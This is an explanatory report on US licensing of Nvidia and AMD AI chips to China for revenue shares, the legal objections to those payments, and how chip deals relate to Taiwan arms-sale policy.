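# Deals linking AI chip sales to China with US trade and Taiwan policy

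## Chip licences, Taiwan policy and what it means to link them

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). It also sells weapons to Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims as its territory. Earlier administrations generally treated both as matters of security and kept them out of trade talks, but President Donald Trump has bargained over both since 2025. His administration has licensed Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, to sell China products that the government had blocked. It has asked for 15% of the money from sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company weakened for the Chinese market, and 25% for the much stronger H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation remains barred. The United States and China also reached a trade truce in October 2025 and have extended it to 10 January 2027. After meeting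 China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026). In early December he had still not decided on the package.

### How a chip comes under control

An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled product abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for controls on "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and keeps the Commerce Control List. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product's entry in that list, the reason for the control and the destination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export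 Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the controls also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. BIS also controls some advanced chips if a foreign factory used American technology, software or equipment to make them.

The technical test for AI chips is mostly a calculation. BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on to get the chip's "total processing performance". An H200 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800.

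BIS can also target individual buyers or sellers. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence. It can also write to particular American firms to tell them that a product now needs a licence for export to China. It did this to the makers of chip-design software in May 2025 and dropped the requirement in July. BIS can impose and lift such controls quickly, which makes them convenient to trade in negotiations.

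The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that their total processing performance is below 21,000, their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

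However, a licence does not guarantee that the chips will be shipped. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved 879,000, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. It was unclear how many of the approved chips reached China. The 2018 act also forbids the government from charging any fee "in connection with" a licence application, which puts the legality of the 15% and 25% payments in doubt.

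The controls that these deals loosened date from October 2022, when BIS under President Joe Biden restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near copies whose chip-to-chip links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 BIS based its thresholds on total processing performance and performance density (processing performance relative to chip area), which caught both replacements. Nvidia then designed the H20, with far less processing power but fast memory. The chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) shows that each threshold shaped the design of the next chip. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List. Biden's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January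 2025, would have exempted close partners from licensing, capped the computing power going to most other countries and kept China under a presumption of denial. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, in a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted computing power in data centres abroad.

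Nvidia and AMD hire Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make these chips. TSMC is a contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's most advanced processors, chiefly in Taiwan. Very few firms can produce such fine circuits in volume, and TSMC also does much of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, so a designer cannot easily take an order elsewhere. China's own factories lack the best chipmaking machines, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict. According to the Congressional Research Service, even Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, got TSMC to make some of its Ascend processors by ordering through other firms. An H200 bound for China is made in Taiwan and then passes through the United States for testing, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff. Washington and Beijing are therefore bargaining over both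 Taiwan's security and chips made in Taiwan.

### US policy on Taiwan

US policy on Taiwan is set out in several documents that are hard to reconcile. On 1 January 1979 the United States opened diplomatic relations with the People's Republic of China (PRC) and broke them off with the government in Taipei. It also moved to end a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan that had been in effect since 1955, as the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) recounts. Under its "one-China" policy, Washington recognises the PRC as China's sole legal government and acknowledges, without endorsing, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Brookings' *Cross-Strait Crossroads* (2026) distinguishes this policy from Beijing's "one-China principle", a much stronger claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of Chinese territory.

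Some members of Congress saw the switch as a betrayal. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which became law on 10 April 1979 and is the only statute among the founding documents. The act says the United States is to provide Taiwan with defensive arms "in such quantity as may be necessary" for its self-defence, and to maintain American capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. It does not oblige the United States to fight for Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* describes how presidents have for decades refused to say whether they would, a practice called strategic ambiguity. The practice is meant to make Beijing allow for possible American intervention, while keeping Taipei from counting on it if Taipei provokes a war. Hunnicutt's *Trump says he discussed Taiwan arms sales with Xi Jinping, decision soon* (2026) reports that, by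 Trump's account to reporters, Xi asked him directly in May 2026 whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump said he had made no commitments on Taiwan.

By contrast, the United States made commitments to Beijing in three joint communiqués, of 1972, 1978 and 1982. In the 1982 communiqué, which deals with arms sales, China affirmed a "fundamental policy" of striving for peaceful reunification, and the United States stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan and intended to reduce them gradually. Beijing cites this text when it asks Washington to stop the sales. But President Ronald Reagan wrote in an accompanying memo that any reduction was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. On that reading, the sharp increase in Chinese military activity around the island over the past five years counts against any reduction.

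Taiwan's leaders were worried about what Reagan's negotiators might concede. On 14 July 1982, about a month before the communiqué appeared, James Lilley, head of the unofficial American mission in Taipei, brought President Chiang Ching-kuo a list of points now called the Six Assurances. Washington had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing on them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It had not changed its position on sovereignty over Taiwan. It would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taiwan to negotiate.

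The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares three official versions of the assurance on consultation. Under Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger's instructions to Lilley said, "We have not agreed to prior consultation on arms sales". Secretary of State George Shultz then cleared a version for Taiwan to publish, which said the United States "has not agreed to consult with the PRC on arms sales to ...". Assistant Secretary John Holdridge told the Senate that the communiqué "should not be read to imply" an agreement to consult Beijing in advance. All three describe what Washington had not agreed to in 1982, and none promises that it would never consult Beijing. Congress has cited the assurances in 11 laws since 2017 without settling how far they bind future policy.

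Trump's talks with Xi turned this point of grammar into a current dispute. Trump acknowledged that they had discussed the arms sales, and asked whether he was supposed to refuse because of "an agreement that was signed in 1982" (quoted in Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (Sim, 2026) reports that Michael DeSombre, the State Department's senior diplomat for East Asia, told a House committee in June that Beijing always raises the subject and that discussing it does not deviate from the assurances. But FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) argues that the conversation could have set the assurance aside, depending on details that neither side has disclosed. DeSombre has a case based on the wording of the texts, but it would be much harder to make if Beijing's answer decided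 whether the package went ahead, because Reagan gave the assurance to tell Chiang that no such arrangement existed.

### What each side can offer or withhold

Washington's main bargaining tools include chip licences, which it can grant or refuse, and arms sales to Taiwan, which it can approve, delay or shrink. It can also raise or lower tariffs, though with less freedom than before. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, so the President has to rely on narrower trade statutes.

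The United States can also change its official wording on Taiwan. It says that it "does not support" Taiwanese independence, and Xi wants it to say that it "opposes" independence. Ker Gibbs, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, argues that the difference is large. Washington's present wording means it would not object if the people of Taiwan settled the island's status for themselves, he argues, whereas the wording Xi wants would mean that it was taking a side and might actively resist. In *Qué debe entender Donald Trump sobre China y Taiwán*, he calls the change potentially the largest US concession to China on Taiwan since the two countries normalised relations.

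China's strongest bargaining tool is its control of rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. It dominates their processing and can restrict their export. It can also place large orders with American firms. On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump spoke of 200 Boeing aircraft and a promise of up to 750, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026).

China's other lever is its power to refuse what Washington offers, since a licence will win few concessions from Beijing if it is unsure that it wants the chips. After BIS approved the H20 in 2025, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip and then effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had built for China. The H200 also needed consent from both governments. BIS opened the way for licences in January 2026, but China first allowed sales only around the middle of the year, judging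 by the quarterly results in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

Some of these concessions are also easier to reverse than others. A government can reimpose tariffs or rare earth restrictions at short notice, and BIS can stop issuing licences. But chips already in Chinese data centres will keep working, and Taiwan cannot recover the months it spends waiting for weapons.

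### Linkage and how to recognise it

Linkage means making a concession on one issue depend on what the other side does on a different issue. Licensing chips on condition that China exports rare earths would be linkage, but licensing them for 25% of the sale price is not, because that bargain is between the US government and Nvidia, and China concedes nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials are concerned that the government is negotiating away security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, and have pointed out that Washington used to refuse when Beijing tried to negotiate on such terms.

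Governments take many decisions around a summit, and two of them falling in the same week proves little. Four questions help to tell a trade from a coincidence:

1. Did an official of either government state the link?
2. Did the timing fit, with one step following closely on the other?
3. Did one side make delivery conditional, holding back its part until the other acted?
4. Did the other side deliver something in return?

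If the answer to the first question is yes, the link is stated. If outsiders are reasoning from timing, leaks or motive, the link is only inferred, however plausible. In 2025, for example, BIS lifted its restriction on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. The timing fits, and China gave at least an undertaking, but the sequence alone does not establish that Washington made one step depend on the other. Establishing that would require officials' statements or the terms of the deal.

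The arms package is harder to classify. Trump called it a negotiating chip, thereby stating that he meant to trade it, but he did not say what he wanted in return. In September 2026, unnamed sources told Reuters that China was offering to help put pressure on Iran in return for a halt to arms sales, as AsiaOne reported. No official had confirmed the offer, so it counts as an inferred link with weak support.

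Official statements also warrant some suspicion. A leader may boast of a deal that never happened, and an administration that has just told Congress that the Six Assurances still stand has a strong reason to deny trading arms sales for anything. Official silence is therefore poor evidence that no link exists. Conditions and deliveries deserve more weight than statements because they are harder to fake.

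Even a proven trade may have had little effect or done harm. The cases raise three questions about the consequences of such deals. The first is whether they lower the risk of war over Taiwan by giving Beijing something it would lose in a conflict. The second is whether they weaken deterrence, which keeps an opponent from attacking by making it expect failure or unacceptable losses. In Taiwan's case, deterrence depends both on weapons arriving and on Beijing's belief that the United States might fight. The third is how far the deals shift the AI balance, meaning the relative AI capability of the two countries. The most usable measure of that balance is the computing power available to each.

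## The H20 chip: banned, then licensed for 15% of sales

The H20 fell below the export limits of October 2023, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed one. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The requirement also applied to AMD's MI308. The government cited the risk that the H20 would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It said the requirement would stay in force "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Companies could still apply for licences, but Nvidia shipped no H20s to China for months.

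The requirement was expensive for both firms. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement began and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Because it had made the chip mainly for China, it also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected. For the following quarter, it forecast another $8 billion in lost sales and total revenue of about $45 billion. AMD expected charges of up to $800 million.

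### From security measure to negotiating chip

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. On 9 June a senior US official said Washington was willing to lift controls on certain chips if China approved exports of rare earths. But two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). He cited the H20 as proof that the administration was tightening controls, and called it "a very upper-end chip".

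The administration reversed course about a month later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, according to Rhodium Group, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. The next day Bessent told Bloomberg TV that the H20 control had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". When the interviewer asked again about a quid pro quo, he called it "all part of a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, also described the decision as part of the trade negotiation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the renewed sales were linked to an agreement with China on rare earth magnets, according to the Associated Press's *‘We negotiated a little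 deal’* (2025).

Officials also argued that the chip was no longer worth controlling. Bessent said in July that the licences depended on a judgement that Huawei and other Chinese firms already made an equivalent chip. By August Trump was calling the H20 "obsolete", and Bessent saw "no national security concerns" in selling it.

This is hard to reconcile with the reason the government gave in April. The H20 had not changed between April and August, and Bessent himself had placed it near the top of the range in June. Either the chip could have strengthened a Chinese supercomputer and Washington gave up some security for a trade deal, or the ban had little security value to begin with. Huawei's progress might explain part of the change, but Bessent offered that explanation in addition to his remark about a negotiating chip.

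The ban had a security rationale with supporters in both parties, whatever use the negotiators later made of it. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, had warned the administration about the H20 in January 2025, well before the Geneva talks. Moolenaar said the committee's investigation had found that the chip played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek.

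The four questions for recognising linkage give a mixed result:

| Question | Evidence on the H20 |
|---|---|
| Did an official state the link? | Yes. Bessent, Lutnick and Sacks all did in July, though Bessent had denied a chips-for-rare-earths trade in June. |
| Did the timing fit? | Yes. The reversal came about a month after the London talks. It also came four days after Huang met Trump. |
| Did one side make delivery conditional? | Not clearly. Bessent's stated condition for licences concerned Huawei's chips, not Chinese exports. |
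| Did China deliver something? | It agreed to ease its rare earth controls, but that undertaking came before the H20 announcement and covered other US concessions too. |

The link between the H20 and trade policy was thus stated, but there is little evidence of what the United States got in return. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Lutnick what the administration had sought from China for relaxing the controls, and what it had secured (Shaheen, 2025). Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the precedent mattered more than the terms. He wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make export controls negotiable and had now succeeded. He expected American allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China when Washington was prepared to trade its restrictions away.

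### The price of a licence

The Commerce Department began issuing Nvidia's licences on 8 August, two days after Huang saw Trump again, according to *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would give the same share of its revenue from the MI308. Trump confirmed the arrangement on 11 August. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. He also said he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something" in return for the release, according to *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (Ruwitch, 2025).

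The officials who normally handle licences had little part in the deal. Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of it from the news, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics, according to Tom's Hardware. Bessent was already thinking about other industries, asking in an interview, "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent*, 2025).

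Krishnamoorthi called the deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls". He argued that if selling a chip to China endangers national security, the government should forbid the sale, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce the danger. He also thought that putting a price on a security concern would signal to China and America's allies that US principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, worried that government agencies might approve harmful exports because they wanted the money.

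Bessent answered that the H20 posed no danger, so nobody was selling security. That would meet Krishnamoorthi's objection for this one chip, but it leaves revenue as the only purpose of the 15% charge. It also does not answer Harrell. According to Ruwitch, Trump suggested he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip for a share of 30% to 50%. At those rates, the government would earn the most from licensing the chips it had the most reason to withhold.

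### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The most direct legal objection is that the Export Control Reform Act bans fees "in connection with" a licence application. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that a share of revenue is such a fee because it is charged on exactly the sales that the licences authorise. Trump's own account that he granted the release in exchange for payment supports this argument.

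The government could argue that the payment is separate from the licence. One BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not list the payment as a condition, and both companies had agreed to pay. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under Biden, considered the legal authority "murky" even for side deals. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees, according to the Congressional Research Service, but its phrase "in connection with" is broad, and the ban would be weak if an agency could avoid it by leaving the payment out of the licence.

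Another objection is that the payment amounts to a tax, which only Congress can impose. Dong relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a particular service from charges that raise general revenue. Fifteen per cent of sales is unrelated to what it costs BIS to review an application. The State Department does charge arms manufacturers an annual fee, but Congress authorized that fee, and it does not rise with the value of their exports.

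The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State", so even Congress could not authorise one. The Supreme Court allows a narrow exception for user fees, which pay for services the government provides to the exporter. In 1998 it struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports that Congress had approved as a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. Courts consider whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the goods, and whether it matches the exporter's use of government services. The 15% share depends entirely on value and matches no service, so it would almost certainly not qualify as a user fee.

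But the Export Clause may not apply to the H20. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and Nvidia ships it from there, so it is arguably never exported "from any State". William Reinsch, a trade specialist, raises this point in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, and Dong accepts that some cases support it, although the Supreme Court has not directly ruled on the question. (The later 25% payment on the H200 is more vulnerable to an Export Clause challenge because those chips pass through the United States.) Reinsch also considers the argument that the charge falls on revenue rather than on the chips, but he expects courts to reject it. The statutory ban on licence fees does not depend on where the chips are made, so it is the stronger ground for challenging the H20 deal.

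Someone would still have to sue, and Nvidia and AMD have little reason to, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. The Export Control Reform Act also shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over its decisions. Dong argues that courts can still hear a claim that an agency broke a clear statutory prohibition. Dong's list of possible plaintiffs includes rival chipmakers, cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, and states that would collect less tax from Nvidia. In January 2026, two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware over the H200 arrangement, relying on the ban on fees, but they asked only for access to company records.

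The administration never turned the 15% into a regulation. In late August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published one, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under the new licences, according to its filing quoted by Capital Brief. Six months later, the *2026 Annual Report* still described the payment only as an "expectation" among officials, now of "15% or more", and again said there was no regulation. By then Nvidia had made about $60 million from licensed H20 sales, so the government's 15% share would have been about $9 million. The report's account of the licences mentions no payment, so it is unclear whether Nvidia paid anything.

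### Why China bought so few

That $60 million is a little over 1% of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in part of a single quarter before the ban. The administration had hoped for much more, though revenue was not its main aim. Lutnick said on CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*. The stack is the chips and software that developers use to build AI systems. The argument is that if Chinese engineers keep writing programs for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will struggle to win them over, and their spending will help Nvidia develop its next generation of chips. Lutnick wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, and said the H20 was only America's "fourth best". Bessent feared that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers spread their products around the world.

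The plan would work only if China was willing to depend on American technology. Rhodium Group points out that Beijing has been trying to end this kind of reliance. Beijing also knew Washington's intentions, because Lutnick had announced them on television.

In July, before the first licences, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip. Nvidia said its chips contained none and nobody could control them remotely. In August Bloomberg reported that Beijing was urging companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia later told its shareholders that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data centre products, even those designed to comply with US controls.

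Bessent took Beijing's advice to buyers as a sign that "they are worried about the Nvidia chips becoming the standard in China". He may well have been right, but this counts against the policy as much as for it, because the more China came to depend on American chips, the more reason Beijing had to keep them out. Reinsch doubts that either selling China chips or withholding them would change its course, because it intends to develop its own advanced chips either way.

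Beijing's discouragement may not explain the whole shortfall, because the August licences covered only certain H20 products and customers. Even after the reversal, Nvidia considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data centre computing at the end of its financial year in January 2026, because it had no competitive product that both governments would approve.

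## The H200 chip: sales to China for a 25% payment

On 8 December 2025, four months after the H20 deal, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China. He wrote on social media that he had told Xi and that "President Xi responded positively!", according to *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025). He said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The policy did not cover Blackwell chips or the next generation, Rubin. The Commerce Department was still working out the details for other chipmakers such as AMD and Intel.

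Huang had discussed export controls with Trump five days earlier. When reporters asked Huang whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, he answered, "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). He had good reason to be unsure after Beijing's treatment of the H20.

Part of the administration's reported reasoning also resembled the reasoning for H20 sales. White House officials thought Huawei's systems were catching up with Nvidia's, according to press reports that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) raised in a letter to Lutnick.

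### How Trump and Huang arrived at 25%

Huang described the negotiation almost a year later, when members of two House committees questioned him behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. The committees released the transcript on 4 December. Huang said Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds. Huang thought this was too high and suggested 15%, the rate he had agreed to for the H20. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," he said (Cameron, 2026).

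Trump had first asked for only 20% of H20 sales, so the 25% for the more powerful H200 supports Harrell's worry about the government's incentives. When the lawmakers asked about Blackwell chips, Huang replied that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of those sales too.

Huang was not a very forthcoming witness. He said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), and White House lawyers had sent his team guidance beforehand. But his account of the bargaining has some support. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day that Trump had personally negotiated the government's cut with Huang. The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* includes Meeks's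 statement.

Meeks also pointed to a $25 million donation that Nvidia made to Trump's White House ballroom project about a month before the H200 decision. Huang said the two were unrelated. Meeks offered no evidence that the donation was a condition for the licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. The timing raises suspicion but does not prove a link, and the same is true of timing in dealings between governments.

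### The January rule

BIS implemented the announcement through its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review, which also covered AMD's MI325X. The rule required testing in an American laboratory and limited a company's exports to half the amount it sold in the United States, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). BIS later approved nearly 580,000 H200s. If the limit applies to each type of chip separately, Nvidia would need to sell about 1.16 million H200s in the United States to export them all.

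The Commerce Department also had to vet the buyers, which Nvidia had praised in December as a "thoughtful balance" between economic and security priorities. But vetting takes place before the sale, and the main worry about AI chips is where they end up afterwards. According to Meeks, Teter said he was not aware of Nvidia checking on any of the H200s it had shipped to China. If nobody else checked either, the government had little way of knowing whether an approved buyer had passed its chips on.

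The rule did not satisfy critics of the sales. The day after its release, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation.

### From a share of revenue to an import tariff

The 25% payment on the H200 is an import tariff, unlike the informal payment on the H20. It is due when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

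Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, seems to have prompted the change. According to Meeks, Teter warned the company that it had no legal or constitutional way simply to hand over profits to the government, and the administration then devised the tariff as a "workaround". Meeks said Teter had already objected to the H20 payment, which may help explain why Nvidia's accounts never showed one. Meeks is a strong critic of the deal and was summarising closed-door testimony, so the word "workaround" may be his own. But the chips' route supports his account, because Nvidia would otherwise have little reason to send them from Taiwan to China through the United States.

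The tariff is easier to defend legally in some respects. Customs officers routinely collect tariffs, and Congress has passed laws that let presidents impose them on national security grounds, so the government no longer has to explain what authority it has to take a share of a company's revenue. The charge also falls, at least formally, on a chip entering the country, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids only taxes on exports.

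A challenger could reply that the import is artificial, and a court might treat the tariff as a tax on exports despite its name. Because the detour means that H200s leave from an American state, the government also can't use its best defence of the H20 deal, which is that H20s do not.

The ban on licence fees remains a problem too. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) lists the 25% cut among the conditions on which BIS could approve a sale. If so, it is hard to argue that the payment is unconnected to the licence. The tariff makes the arrangement look more like ordinary trade law, but Nvidia still pays to sell a controlled chip to China.

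### From application to delivery

The best evidence on the licences is the government's records of applications, which Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published on 19 November 2026 using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. Of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send by May 2026, BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, and most of the other 300,000 or so appear to have been AMD chips.

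Many of the larger approvals were for 75,000 chips from a single supplier. Nvidia was allowed to send that many each to Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. AMD received similar permissions for subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance, and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. BIS may therefore have capped the number of chips each supplier could send to each buyer, which would explain why Alibaba got so little of what it asked for.

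Hardly any of these chips shipped for months. In March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had US clearance for "many customers" and was preparing to restart H200 production. Nvidia received orders, but the Chinese companies later told it that they could not complete the purchases, according to The Straits Times' *China will open its market to AI chips from US*. Officials in Beijing were delaying the purchases. On his way home from the Beijing summit in May, Trump said that China had not approved the chips "because they chose not to, they want to develop their own". In the records that Mast published, the orders Mathur describes were still marked "not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

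By then Beijing had started to let in small quantities of H200s. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could receive permission to buy some for training AI models, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The total might be fewer than 200,000. For inference, which means running a trained model, officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors. Beijing was in effect rationing the H200, admitting it for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and keeping the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

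ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August, under import licences that China granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). China now had its own licensing system, which was stricter than Washington's. Buyers had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

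In November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Another source said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. Small numbers had also arrived through intermediaries.

Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s. By the end of October, the asking price of a server with eight of the chips had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The shortage of H200s in China was due much more to Beijing's policy than to a lack of buyers.

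### Why the figures do not add up

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The number of chips depends on the price, which has to be inferred. If an eight-chip server sold for about $300,000 one year before the October price, each chip cost at most $37,500, because the server also contains other parts. At prices between $25,000 and $37,500 per chip, Nvidia sold between 64,000 and 96,000 chips.

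That total fits the reports from mainland China quite well. Several companies with 10,000 chips each would account for a large part of it, and it is below the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly willing to let in.

The Hong Kong stockpile is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, about six times those sales. The stockpile is also slightly larger than the total number of H200s approved up to May. BIS may have approved more after that, or the two sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Nvidia or its distributors may also have still owned most of the chips, since a company normally records a sale only when the customer takes control of the goods. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

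Even the $2.4 billion sales figure is somewhat uncertain, because it is based on what Nvidia told investors and the company has not yet filed its accounts. NPR reported that in early December Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal control over financial reporting and would delay its quarterly filings.

The same uncertainty affects any estimate of what the government earned. Its 25% share of the $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million. Eastland and Ford report that sales in the previous quarter, when China first allowed them, were less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. The later $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of that revenue, which implies a quarterly total of roughly $109 billion. If the previous quarter's total was no larger, the first sales were below $1.1 billion and the government's share of them was below about $275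 million. The government would then have received between $600 million and $875 million over the two quarters.

But the tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, whether or not a Chinese customer has paid for it. If all the H200s in Hong Kong passed through an American port first, the tariff on them would be about $3.75 billion at $25,000 a chip, or less if customs valued them below the sale price. Even the lowest of these estimates is far more than the roughly $9 million that 15% of H20 sales would have raised. The tariff would still raise little compared with 25% of the market Nvidia was hoping for. Huang told the House committees that the Chinese business Nvidia had "left behind" was worth about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion.

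### Approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list

Four buyers in the licence records caused the most controversy. All are now on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military. The figures and dates below come from Eastland and Ford and from the committee's data as reported by The Straits Times.

| Company | Chips requested | Chips approved | When the Pentagon listed it |
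|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then in June 2026 |
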